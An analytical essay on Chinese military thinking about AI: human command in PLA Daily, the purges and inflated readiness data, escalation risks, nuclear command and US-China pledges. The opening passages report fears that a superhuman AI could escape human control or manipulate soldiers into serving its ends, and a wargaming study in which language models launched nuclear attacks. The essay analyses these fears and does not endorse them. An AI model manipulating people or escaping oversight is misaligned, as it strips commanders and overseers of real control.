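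Rong and Hu described a dilemma for deterrence. If a state forbids AGI to fire weapons, those weapons frighten an enemy much less, but if the state allows it, a machine makes life-and-death decisions. They mentioned a wargaming study in which language models launched nuclear attacks, and attributed it to Cornell University. Its researchers worked at other American institutions, and the study was probably credited to Cornell because the university hosted the online archive where the paper appeared. Rong and Hu may therefore have known this research only second-hand.

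Immediately after this, they raised their question about supervising an AI that surpasses people, but did not answer it. They reported Hinton's doubt, saying he had never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent. The passage is only one paragraph long.

They also described how people could lose control more subtly, through persuasion. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had argued that computers wouldn't need killer robots, because they could persuade people to pull the trigger. This should worry any army that relies on human approval, since soldiers could approve every shot and still be serving the machine's ends. But Rong and Hu quickly turned to the machine's users, warning that people with bad intentions could use AGI to manipulate a country's will to fight.

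They concluded that AI must remain under human control because people might misuse it in a moment of passion and because it inherits bias from the people who train it. This conclusion is less bold than the fears that precede it. Neither reason involves an AI with goals of its own, and they didn't resolve their earlier doubt about whether people could keep control. They said that AI should be "aligned" with human values, the term Western safety researchers use, but didn't say how. In an afterword, the editor Ye Chaoyang added that nobody can stop technology from developing, and that whoever recognises its potential will be better placed to win.

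Wang and colleagues found that military authors paid "little attention" to uncontrolled AI, but the article appeared in the period they studied, so at least some military authors did discuss it. Takagi also found articles from 2023 about unmanned weapons going out of control. At least one of these writers wanted to prevent flaws in design and manufacture, which is a more ordinary concern because engineers can correct the code of a drone that attacks the wrong people. Rong and Hu were asking what happens when a machine is cleverer than its engineers.

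### Fears that American military writers share

Bresnick and Takagi both conclude that Chinese worries about military AI closely resemble American ones. American writers also fear bad data and deception. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) calls it almost a cliché that the US military's AI is only as good as its inputs. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) warns that the Pentagon's rush to adopt language models could weaken human judgment. PLA Daily gave a similar warning three months later. Annett and Giordano (2026), of the US National Defense University, examine in *Losing the Loop* how increasingly autonomous systems change people's role in decisions.

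The American paper *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that armies should stop concentrating on how reliable a model is and ask how well people and AI think together under uncertainty. PLA-linked engineers are interested in this too. Wang and colleagues describe research on adjusting an AI's recommendations to its user's background, interests and stage in a decision. This could help a tired officer find the right page, but it could also make sycophancy worse if the software began to adjust its conclusions as well as how it presents them.

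Other fears reflect China's own circumstances. Chinese writers complain about a lack of combat data. American writers have less reason to, because US forces have fought repeatedly in recent decades. Chinese experts also worry about poor sensors and a shortage of common technical standards. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance feared that trade disputes with Washington would make it "impossible" for Chinese companies to buy the best foreign technology. Many of the Chinese writers Bresnick studied believed that the United States led in military AI, while American officials were warning that China might overtake it.

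PLA writers also fear how AI will change American behaviour. Shi Haiming and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that autonomous weapons would make "an individual hegemonic country" more willing to intervene abroad, since fewer of its soldiers would be at risk. In February 2025 one of the PLA's official social media accounts accused Google of endangering the world by loosening its limits on military uses of its AI. PLA writers seldom ask in public whether China's own autonomous weapons might make Beijing more willing to intervene abroad.

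Given Bresnick's evidence, Wang and colleagues seem to list too many fears as largely missing from PLA writing. The Chinese writers he studied often discussed escalation, and some feared that terrorists would obtain AI-enabled equipment. One thought that people might not be able to fully control AI systems, which could endanger society. Uncontrolled AI is still the clearest gap, because neither Bresnick nor Takagi found much about an AI that pursues its own goals.

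Wang and colleagues also found no PLA article or report about making AI "politically reliable", although Chinese civilian regulators penalise AI output that damages the PLA's image. The researchers suggest that the PLA may assume its systems will follow the Party line. If so, it is trusting developers to have solved a version of the alignment problem, because a model that follows the Party line in tests may not follow it everywhere else. In the United States, the Trump administration and Anthropic have fought publicly over who decides what military AI may do.

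## Who decides, the commander or the machine, in Chinese military writing

PLA Daily has said since at least 2018 that a human commander must make the final decision in war, however good the software becomes. Some American analysts think China's leaders may want AI to make up for officers they don't trust. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an officer can keep the final say and still approve whatever the software recommends.

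### "Humans plan and AI executes"

On 31 December 2024, a PLA Daily article favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*. Machines would analyse data and suggest actions, and commanders would decide. The article argued that AI often lacks originality and can't reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them.

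PLA Daily has repeatedly raised the issue of responsibility. Lim cites a 2025 article that argued AI can't settle who should have command authority, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. On 3 December 2026, People's Daily Online reprinted a PLA Daily article that listed value judgments, insight into the nature of war and "ultimate responsibility" among the things only people can take on.

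If software recommends shelling a warehouse that turns out to be full of refugees, a court can try the officer who gave the order but not the software. The prospect of a trial may make the officer check the recommendation more carefully. But this argument only establishes who takes the blame, not whether the officer or the software has better judgment. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a recommendation is formally responsible for it but has decided very little.

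The rule also leaves room for autonomous weapons, because it is mainly about who commands the army and much less about who controls each weapon. If a commander orders a swarm of drones to destroy every radar in a valley, and the drones pick out the radars themselves, a human has planned and AI has executed, but nobody has approved each attack. According to Lim, PLA Daily writers let commanders delegate limited autonomy to machines as long as the commanders can still intervene. Stephen Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes the same division, with drones and robotic dogs at the front getting more freedom to move and fire while people keep command at headquarters.

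### How often PLA Daily affirms human command

Lim used keywords to search the full text of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. An article counted as affirming human command if it explicitly gave a person the final decision or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
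|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirm the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

PLA Daily has clearly not dropped the rule as it has become keener on AI, but its emphasis on the rule has grown only a little. If the share had stayed at 4.7%, the newspaper would have printed about 117 such articles in 2025 instead of 153, so two-thirds of the increase since 2018 comes from writing more about AI. Articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled, so the insistence on human authority grew only slightly among them. The 2018 figure is also small, and another 14 such articles that year would have made the 2018 and 2025 shares equal.

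The low shares don't mean 94% of the articles reject the rule, since a writer describing AI in a warehouse has no reason to discuss who commands in battle. Lim found almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders with machines.

Lim acknowledges that keyword searches have limits. Neither a person nor a trained classifier judged each article, so the counts measure how often the newspaper uses certain language, not what each writer meant. An article reporting that American drones keep a human in the loop might count as an affirmation, while one that defended human command in unusual words might not. The method also gives a slogan in an article's last paragraph the same weight as a page of argument.

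### Officers whom the leadership may not trust

The PLA is running short of experienced commanders while insisting that they are irreplaceable. On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations into General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and General Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. According to Lim, they were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Zhang Shengmin, the commission's only remaining member besides Xi, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders.

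Xi could fill the commission at a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee, and Lim infers from the delay that Xi can tolerate the vacancies. He may accept weaker forces in exchange for loyalty, or he may now run the military through his personal staff and regard the commission as largely ceremonial.

Two papers link this distrust to AI, but they focus on different faults in the officers. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) says that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. It suggests that the PLA may be tempted to use AI as an alternative to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) focuses more on disloyalty. It suggests that if corruption continues in the high command, leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to get around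 officers who might not obey.

Inexperienced and disloyal officers would require different software. An inexperienced officer needs good advice, which decision-support software could supply without breaking PLA Daily's rule. A disloyal officer could ignore good advice, so the leadership would need software that sent orders directly to units or monitored the officer for signs of disobedience. Nouwens thinks AI-enabled command is a long way off in any case, because the PLA lacks trustworthy data and skilled people, and sees political risks in it.

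Xi has kept pressing for more military AI since the purge. On 30 July 2026, he told a Politburo study session to expand the military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an intelligent military system, according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). In the same speech, he demanded political loyalty, the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces and a continued fight against corruption. Lim thinks Xi may be betting on AI to offset the damage from the purges.

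That is possible, but Xi was already calling for faster intelligentization in 2017, when the commission was at full strength. The later purges can't have caused that policy, though they may have given him another reason to pursue it. His July speech fits equally well with an ordinary wish to keep up with the Americans. In Xinhua's account, he said nothing about AI making up for weak commanders.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

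The best evidence about what the PLA wants from AI comes from its requests for proposals, which invite companies to bid for contracts. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find and translate the documents, then reviewed a large subset themselves.

Many of the requests are for decision-support systems. One sought software that would use past events to predict how similar ones would develop. Another was for a tool to help operational-level commanders plan a response to "major international and domestic events". A third was for a system that would let users control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In targeting, most requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few concerned assessing the damage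 after a strike. The requests mostly leave out choosing the weapon and ordering the attack, which fits PLA Daily's rule fairly well. However, the collection contains no classified documents, and requests for those two steps are the ones the PLA would be most likely to keep secret.

The requests also don't show what the PLA ended up using. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues had no information on how well the resulting systems worked. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual requests because of their sensitivity, so others can't easily check them.

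A request for planning software doesn't show why the buyer wants it. The summary of the *Wish List* report says the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weak officers, but the report's conclusions say only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in them for this reason. The conclusions cite an essay that Bresnick published in Foreign Affairs in December 2024, not the requests. Every advanced military is buying such software, including the US military, whose officers have plenty of combat experience. It is therefore reasonable to infer from the purchases that China's leaders want AI to stand in for their officers, but the purchases don't prove it.

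One request comes closer to showing distrust of people. It was for software that would score "personnel" and give early warning about them, based on how many websites they had registered on that the PLA considered dangerous. These included gambling, loan and pornography sites, whose users are easy to blackmail. Probasco and colleagues couldn't tell whether the people under surveillance would be PLA staff. Even if they were, the request is about security leaks and isn't evidence of whether the PLA trusts its generals' decisions.

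Distrust might slow the adoption of AI. Bresnick argues in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making may make it harder to use decision-support systems. If a brigade commander has to ask permission before changing a plan, software that spots an opportunity in seconds won't help much.

### The AI commander that fights only in simulations

In May 2024, engineers led by Jia Chenxing at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College published a paper about a "virtual commander". They modelled it on human commanders' experience, ways of thinking, personalities and even flaws. It has supreme command only in computer war games involving all branches of the PLA. Chen attributes this limit to the principle that "the Party commands the gun", under which only the Central Military Commission can mobilise the PLA.

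Software built for war games normally stays in war games, and a simulated general that lost a real battle would be useless. The word "caged" in Chen's headline is therefore not good evidence that the engineers fear what the AI commander might do outside. The principle is also much older than AI and concerns the Party's authority over its generals rather than the dangers of machines.

The project shows how an AI commander could become useful without breaking the rule. Nouwens explains that PLA researchers want to use simulations to train forces that have never fought and to produce data for a future "command brain". Officers who spend years losing to the virtual commander in exercises may learn to trust its judgment over their own, and may keep doing so in a war even though they formally make every decision.

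### How false reports could reach the software

Lim argues that the purges could make the AI meant to compensate for them less reliable. For example, ten missile brigades might each have 40 launchers, of which 30 work. The brigade commanders have seen their superiors disappear and don't want to look incompetent, so each reports that 38 work. An officer at headquarters who knows how people write such reports might discount the figures by a quarter, but decision-support software would add them up and plan for 380 working launchers when there are only 300. If the PLA later trains a new model on the same records, that model will also overestimate how many launchers work.

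False reports affect some systems far more than others. Software that plans supplies or rates the readiness of units depends on what people report, while software that recognises ships in satellite images depends mostly on sensors. According to Lim, false reports would therefore do the most harm to the systems that might appeal most to leaders who distrust their officers.

Others had already described parts of this mechanism. In 2025 the Foreign Policy Research Institute warned that if the PLA trained its planning software on censored intelligence, China could enter a conflict over Taiwan overestimating its own strength. Lim credits Rob Pierce with predicting that the purges would produce scripted exercises and inflated readiness reports, and Christopher Nye with arguing that they would leave Xi cut off from reality. Lim added to this work by checking whether PLA Daily discusses the link.

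The articles discuss the quality of AI's data and the fabrication of data separately. About 340 connect AI with the quality or management of data, rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. Some are technically sophisticated, and one warns that skewed training data could make a system fire at secondary targets. The phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Lim used several combinations of terms to search the well over a hundred articles that mention both AI and the integrity of data, and found none suggesting that frightened officers might corrupt the data for military AI. They discussed civilian fraud, enemy deception or technical flaws.

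Lim offers two explanations for this silence. PLA officers may understand the problem but be unable to write about it, since that would mean blaming Xi's own campaign in the newspaper of the commission he chairs. Or they may not have noticed it. The first explanation seems more likely. At the end of 2025, the commission issued disciplinary regulations that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that units lie. PLA writers know that bad data ruins AI, and they could easily conclude that the lies will end up in the software.

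Lim goes further and argues that an army can't fix a problem it can't discuss in its own press. This is too strong, because the PLA also has classified reports and closed meetings, where an engineer might say that a readiness database is full of bad data without mentioning who frightened the officers. Open debate would still help, since engineers at one institute could learn from another's mistakes.

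It is also uncertain how much the purges have increased lying. The rise in mentions of fabrication may reflect the new regulations rather than more fabrication. Fear could deter some officers from inflating their reports if inspectors often caught those who did. AI could help catch inflated reports by comparing a unit's claims with its fuel use, repair records and satellite images, but commanders may not want software that exposes their subordinates, and possibly themselves.

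### Why PLA Daily insists on human command

Foreign public relations is the weakest explanation for the newspaper's insistence, though it may explain more of what the defence ministry tells foreign reporters. PLA Daily is published in Chinese for Chinese soldiers, and few foreigners were likely to read, for example, an August 2026 article by Liu Zhucheng and He Lijun about a company in the 77th Group Army. Soldiers there wondered why they would need a company commander if AI could direct battles. The company's Party branch organised a role-play about a hard march through the mountains, in which some exhausted soldiers asked for ten minutes' rest. The "AI commander" checked their vital signs, judged that they had not reached their limits and ordered them on. The human commander let them rest for a few minutes and told them about Chinese heroism in the Korean War. Many of the soldiers preferred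 the human, saying that a machine would never tuck in their blankets at night.

The contest was hardly fair, because the rules required the AI to follow a preset algorithm. A modern language model might well have suggested both the rest and the story. The company's political instructor, the officer responsible for Party work and morale, played the human commander. That choice is more revealing, because much of what the article presents as irreplaceably human is political work.

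That supports a second explanation, Party control. PLA commanders share power with political officers. The Washington Times (2025) reported the view of Larry Wortzel, a retired American officer, that this arrangement leaves the PLA without an effective command structure and that AI weapons will make the problem worse. However, Lim found that when PLA Daily defends human command, it uses operational language well over 20 times as often as the language of Party control. Lim points out that this doesn't rule out a political motive, because professional and political duties overlap in the PLA. Writers may leave out the Party's authority because nobody is allowed to dispute it. In October 2026, another PLA Daily article recommended delegating authority flexibly in intelligentized warfare, but only on the premise of "centralised and unified command".

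Party control can't fully explain the preference for human commanders, because it doesn't always favour people over machines. The Party might prefer software that obeyed its leadership perfectly to a general with his own allies and ambitions. The principle that the Party commands the gun explains why nobody in PLA Daily proposes putting an AI in charge of the army, but it explains less well why a company commander should overrule an algorithm about a rest break.

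Officers also have an interest in the rule. Lim suggests that defending the commander's authority protects the standing of professional officers against both algorithms and politicians. The PLA usually gives AI the work of sorting information and drafting options, which is largely staff officers' work, and leaves the decisions to commanders. This suits commanders, but they don't control the newspaper, and if they were using it mainly to protect themselves, it would be odd for the newspaper to publish so much enthusiasm for automation.

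Caution is the explanation the texts support most directly. PLA writers give detailed technical reasons to doubt AI's advice, and if advice may be wrong, it makes sense for a person to check it. But caution doesn't explain why the rule is so vague. A cautious army would also want to specify how much time a commander needs to check a recommendation, or which decisions it will never give to software, and "the commander decides" doesn't specify either. Many PLA writers probably believe in the rule out of caution, but because of Party control, none of them could publish an argument for abandoning it.

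### The American rule on human judgment

American policy is more specific than PLA Daily's formula that the final decision rests with a human commander, but it sounds less strict. A Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and what counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. If a commander's final decision can be an order given to a swarm an hour before it attacks, PLA Daily's formula allows much the same weapons as the directive.

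The directive and the newspaper article differ more in how anyone could enforce them. The directive is public, binds the Pentagon, and requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Congress and journalists can ask whether those reviews took place. The PLA may have similar internal rules, but an officer can't learn from the article which systems need approval, or from whom.

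Both armies are also in a hurry. *China's AI Arsenal* says the American rule depends on well-trained, experienced personnel, and suggests that the balance between human and AI decisions may settle the competition between the two militaries. It also reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered a "wartime approach to blockers" that delay military AI. The order doesn't repeal the requirement for human judgment, but officials under pressure to remove delays may start to treat careful reviews as delays. American officers have more combat experience to draw on when they disagree with a machine, but it helps only if they have time to use it.

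## How Chinese strategists think AI could start or widen a war

Most Chinese scholars who have written about AI and escalation (a conflict spreading or growing more violent) expect AI to make escalation harder to control. Many of them work for the PLA or the defence industry. They also worry that AI will weaken strategic stability, in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or by rushing to build more weapons. Their warnings conflict with an older strand of Chinese military thought, in which a crisis is an opportunity and a little escalation can be useful.

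### Two reviews of Chinese journals

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 58 journal articles published from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities. These writers thought AI would undermine strategic stability, most often because it could cause miscalculation or escalation, or weaken a country's ability to retaliate. They worried that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems or leave it less time to respond to an attack. Their examples included the American AGM-158C anti-ship missile and software that finds and exploits flaws in computer networks.

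These experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compares this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. Such mistakes can be dangerous because a country that fears weapons its rival doesn't have may build more of its own. Chinese experts often cited the gap with the United States as a reason to invest more in AI weapons.

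Bresnick (2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese articles for *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* and found that almost every paper that discussed AI's role in escalation argued that AI would make dangerous spirals harder to control. The review drew on the same research on journals from 2020 to 2022 as his study of the PLA's technical problems. He told Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, that he began reading the articles partly because people kept assuring him that China cared less than America about the risks of AI.

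The agreement is striking, but Bresnick doesn't say how many of the papers discussed escalation, and he cautions that none of this literature is authoritative PLA guidance. Both reviews cover only writing from before the war on Iran, which may have changed some of these writers' minds.

### How a crisis could become a war

One danger is that events will move too fast for diplomacy. Suppose Chinese software detects American bombers leaving Guam and recommends moving missiles out of their shelters. American software then detects the missiles and recommends striking them before they scatter. Each recommendation might be sensible on its own, but the bombers may only be on an exercise, and a diplomat who could explain this may need hours to reach the right person. Scholars at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, whom Bresnick quotes, expect the large-scale use of military AI to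 increase the "uncertainty and uncontrollability" of crises, and scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force agree.

Unmanned systems also make signals harder to read. When a crewed warship stops short of another country's waters, its captain is probably showing restraint. If an unmanned ship stops, an admiral may have ordered it, the software may have triggered the stop, or the radio link may have failed. In a 2022 article on AI and strategic stability in *Global Review*, the journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, Zhang Dongdong argued that because AI systems are opaque, neither side can accurately judge why the other's system acted or what it will do next (cited in Yuan, 2026, *China and AI-Military Integration*). An anonymous Chinese official gave an American researcher a similar example, of unintended escalation over a drone.

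AI could also make governments more willing to use force, since a government that loses a drone doesn't have to explain the deaths of sailors. This could tempt Beijing to take risks as easily as Washington. The experts in CSET's review were optimistic that AI would lower the cost of deploying forces and using them to send signals. But PLA-affiliated experts whom Bresnick quotes warn that using lethal autonomous weapons, and letting them make decisions, "may lead to escalation of conflicts".

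False alarms are a more technical problem. Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank, wrote about them in the Shanghai news outlet The Paper in April 2025. According to the Jamestown Foundation, he described several ways AI in nuclear command systems could increase the risk of escalation. Yuan cites the article on the danger that an opponent or third party might contaminate an AI's training data so that it misclassifies what it detects. A warning system might then mistake a satellite launch for a missile attack, and a leader could have only minutes to decide whether to believe the warning.

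The last danger especially worries Chinese strategists because it concerns China's own nuclear forces. China's deterrent depends on a second strike, so enough of its missiles must survive a surprise attack to retaliate. Many are on trucks and submarines, which survive by hiding, but AI can search huge numbers of satellite images and sonar recordings for them. Yuan cites a 2020 article on how such searches could threaten hidden launchers, which Wu Xiaolong, Shi Zhaozu and Xia Liangbing published in a Chinese journal on missile technology. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao applied the argument to the United States in *Global Review* in 2025.

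Suppose China had 100 mobile launchers and the United States could find 60 of them. An attack would leave 40, enough to destroy many American cities, so a rational president wouldn't attack. If AI helped the Americans find 95, only five would survive, and missile defences might stop their missiles. AI could have this effect without being used in nuclear weapons, since conventional missiles could destroy many of the launchers. Chinese leaders who feared such an attack might build more missiles. They might also prepare to fire them at the first warning, which would make any false alarm much more dangerous.

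Even if American planners don't intend to strike first, countries that distrust each other will want the ability to find each other's missiles, and each will assume the worst about the other's reasons. On this problem, Yuan cites a 2018 report on AI and international security by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University.

### Qi Haotian's argument that strong and weak AI are both dangerous

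In 2021, Qi Haotian, a scholar of international relations at Peking University, made one of the fullest Chinese arguments that AI could upset relations between China and the United States, whether it works well or badly.

The first half of the argument uses the game theory concept of the "shadow of the future". Rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time have reason to show restraint, because cheating now would hurt them later. Nuclear deterrence works partly this way, since a first strike won't end the conflict if the other country can strike back. Qi thinks more precise weapons weaken this reason for restraint by making a single decisive blow look possible.

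As an invented example, suppose restraint is worth 10 points a year to each country, while a surprise attack is worth 50 points once and nothing afterwards. If there is a 90% chance each year that the relationship will continue, restraint is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, or 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100 points in total, which is twice the value of attacking. If new weapons make each side fear a decisive attack and the chance falls to 70%, restraint is worth only 10 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 33 points, which is less than the value of attacking. Attacking becomes more attractive even though neither country has become more aggressive, because each is less confident that the relationship will last.

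Qi adds that a country can cause this just by seeming to have such weapons, which makes the Chinese habit of overestimating American AI more worrying. Cyberattacks create similar pressure, because a country that expects hackers to blind its sensors may use its weapons while it can still aim them.

Qi also doubts that software could tell a bluff from the start of a real offensive, so it might ignore a serious threat or overreact to an empty one. A third party could also deceive the software and provoke a quarrel between Beijing and Washington.

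Qi sees some benefit in AI-enabled war games, which could show leaders where a reckless decision might lead. But Qi thinks keeping a human in the loop solves the problem "only partially". If software determines which reports an officer reads and how serious they look, it has already shaped the officer's decision. That objection applies to PLA Daily's rule that the commander decides.

Qi's description of AI as a statistical tool without common sense fits the systems of 2021 better than today's. More capable AI may make fewer of the mistakes described in the second half of the argument, but it would strengthen the first half, since better sensors and weapons make a knockout blow more plausible. Much of the reasoning draws on American scholarship. It is distinctively Chinese mainly in its emphasis on the United States as the country whose military plans most unsettle the balance.

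### Crises as opportunities

Chinese military theorists have traditionally been more confident. According to Bresnick, they believe China can benefit from the opportunities a crisis creates, and official PLA guidance from 2013 stated that measured escalation could help achieve political goals. Some Chinese military scholars have also written that a limited use of force can deter an enemy by showing what China can do.

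This confidence depends on being able to control escalation, which the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* emphasizes. Chinese strategists seem optimistic that planning and technology can keep a local conventional war limited. They are less optimistic about controlling nuclear escalation, and Bresnick notes that their views on controlling war have become more cautious in recent years.

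Beijing's behaviour has often fitted the confident theory. It cut off military communication channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, it didn't answer calls from the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Senior US officials believe that China takes risks near American forces to make them change their lawful operations. But the unanswered calls may have a more ordinary explanation, such as officers being afraid to speak without permission.

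The scholars who worry about AI are in effect saying that leaders may be unable to stop a crisis from escalating. For example, China might fire a missile past an American ship as a warning. A captain with time to think might recognise it as one, but an automated defence system might fire back at the launcher before anyone has worked out China's intent. Bresnick concludes that these scholars appear to disagree with existing Chinese crisis theory, most of which predates military AI, but he saw no sign in 2024 that Beijing would soon change its approach.

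Nuclear weapons make this disagreement more serious because some military equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces. A satellite might warn of nuclear attack and also help guide conventional missiles. Yuan reports that Chinese thinking about a war over Taiwan includes the benefits and risks of a pre-emptive strike on such American satellites. Washington might take a strike meant only to blind American ships as preparation for a nuclear attack.

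### An unmanned vessel lost off Taiwan

Suppose an American unmanned vessel that listens for submarines stops transmitting 150 kilometres east of Taiwan. Its power supply has failed, but neither government knows this. The Chinese and American assumptions described above could lead the two governments to interpret the silence very differently.

| Question | What Washington might assume | What Beijing might assume |
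|---|---|---|
| What was the vessel doing? | Patrolling lawfully in international waters | Learning to track the submarines that carry China's nuclear missiles |
| Why did it go silent? | China jammed or seized it | The Americans silenced it on purpose and it is still working |
| How risky is a firm response? | Not very, since nobody was on board | Not very, since nobody was on board |
| When should the two sides talk? | At once, to prevent a clash | Once Beijing has decided what it can gain |

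The two sides agree only on the third question, and their shared answer may be the most dangerous. China sends ships to recover the wreck, and the United States sends destroyers to stop them. American software trained on Chinese exercises might classify the gathering ships as the start of a blockade, while Chinese software might classify the destroyers as a submarine hunt. Before the two governments speak, their software may have given each of them plenty of evidence that the other is preparing for war.

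In a crisis, American and Chinese analysts would also worry about opposite faults in the other side's AI. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, fears that AI will give the PLA a "blind confidence" that could help start a war over Taiwan. The Chinese experts that CSET studied feared that American AI would work too well. An American might therefore try to calm the crisis by showing how good US sensors are, hoping to make the PLA less confident, but only persuade Beijing that Chinese submarines are in danger.

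A real incident ended better in December 2016, when the Chinese navy took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea and returned it five days later, after diplomats had talked. Neither side had software recommending a response within minutes. Reliable channels between their militaries could also help the two governments handle such an incident better, and in September 2026 they agreed to speed up work on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

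### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network of sensors, computers, radio links and people that a government uses to detect an attack, decide what to do and send orders to its nuclear forces. AI could help with any of these steps without deciding to launch a missile.

Some Chinese authors see advantages in using AI for command. Yuan, a specialist on Chinese security at the University of Sydney, cites a 2022 PLA Daily article by Zhou Guohui and colleagues, who wanted to bring AI into military command faster. Li Teng and colleagues made a similar case in a technical journal in March 2026. Besides adding speed, which attracts the PLA to military AI in general, AI could improve early warning in nuclear command and help defend networks against hackers. Better warning might prevent a war, for example by showing that an apparent missile is a research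 rocket.

AI's speed can be harmful if it leaves leaders less time to doubt a warning. Yuan cites recent articles by Yang Zhirui and Lu Chuanying on the risks of autonomous weapons, errors nobody can explain, misjudgments under time pressure, and escalation based on corrupted data. The Chinese debate resembles the Western one, and Chinese analysts still have fairly little trust in AI for nuclear command and insist that people remain central to it.

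Yuan finds the Chinese experts calmer than their individual warnings suggest. They see no clear sign that any nuclear power intends to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, and they expect AI to affect conventional weapons more. They are also generally confident that strategic stability will survive, because nuclear powers can harden, hide and duplicate their forces. This confidence conflicts with the prediction elsewhere in Yuan's paper that American sensing and missile defence will upset the nuclear balance. Stability could hold for now, because current sensors still miss a great deal, and fail later as they improve, but Yuan doesn't say when that would happen.

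The evidence for some of these claims is thin. Yuan writes that American military AI would undermine crisis stability and drive an arms race, but the footnote reads only "Chinese sources here", apparently an unfilled placeholder. There is little public information about how far China has brought AI into its own nuclear command. Chinese authors write much more freely about American and Russian systems, so their published caution is a poor guide to what the PLA's nuclear forces are building.

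### The promise of November 2024

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*. They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently and responsibly. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, a US national security memo from the month before had ruled out using AI to get around the country's launch procedures, but China had resisted making a public declaration.

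The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings, intelligence and lists of options that lead to it. Suppose an AI reports with 97% certainty that an attack is coming and offers a president three ways to retaliate. If the president picks one within four minutes, a human has arguably controlled the decision, even if there was no attack. Britain, France and the United States have made a broader commitment, which Yuan quotes, to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

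Biden and Xi also didn't define "human control" or say how each country could check that the other was keeping the promise. Verification would be difficult, since neither country is likely to show the other its nuclear command software. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argues that the promise still reduced the fear that major powers would automate nuclear launches, and showed that they could agree on something in this field. China gave up little by making the promise, because its leaders have strong reasons to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves.

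Donald Trump's return to office left the promise in some doubt. Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House urged him and Xi to reaffirm it, and the South China Morning Post reported that the two sides might discuss it in more detail. Trump said afterwards that they had talked about "denuclearization", but Foreign Minister Wang Yi's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

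In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) concern the risks and benefits of AI in general. At a meeting in China in November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no new arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026).

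The closest thing to a reaffirmation came on 20 November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says the understanding covers "major" decisions and that neither side has explained how it will work.

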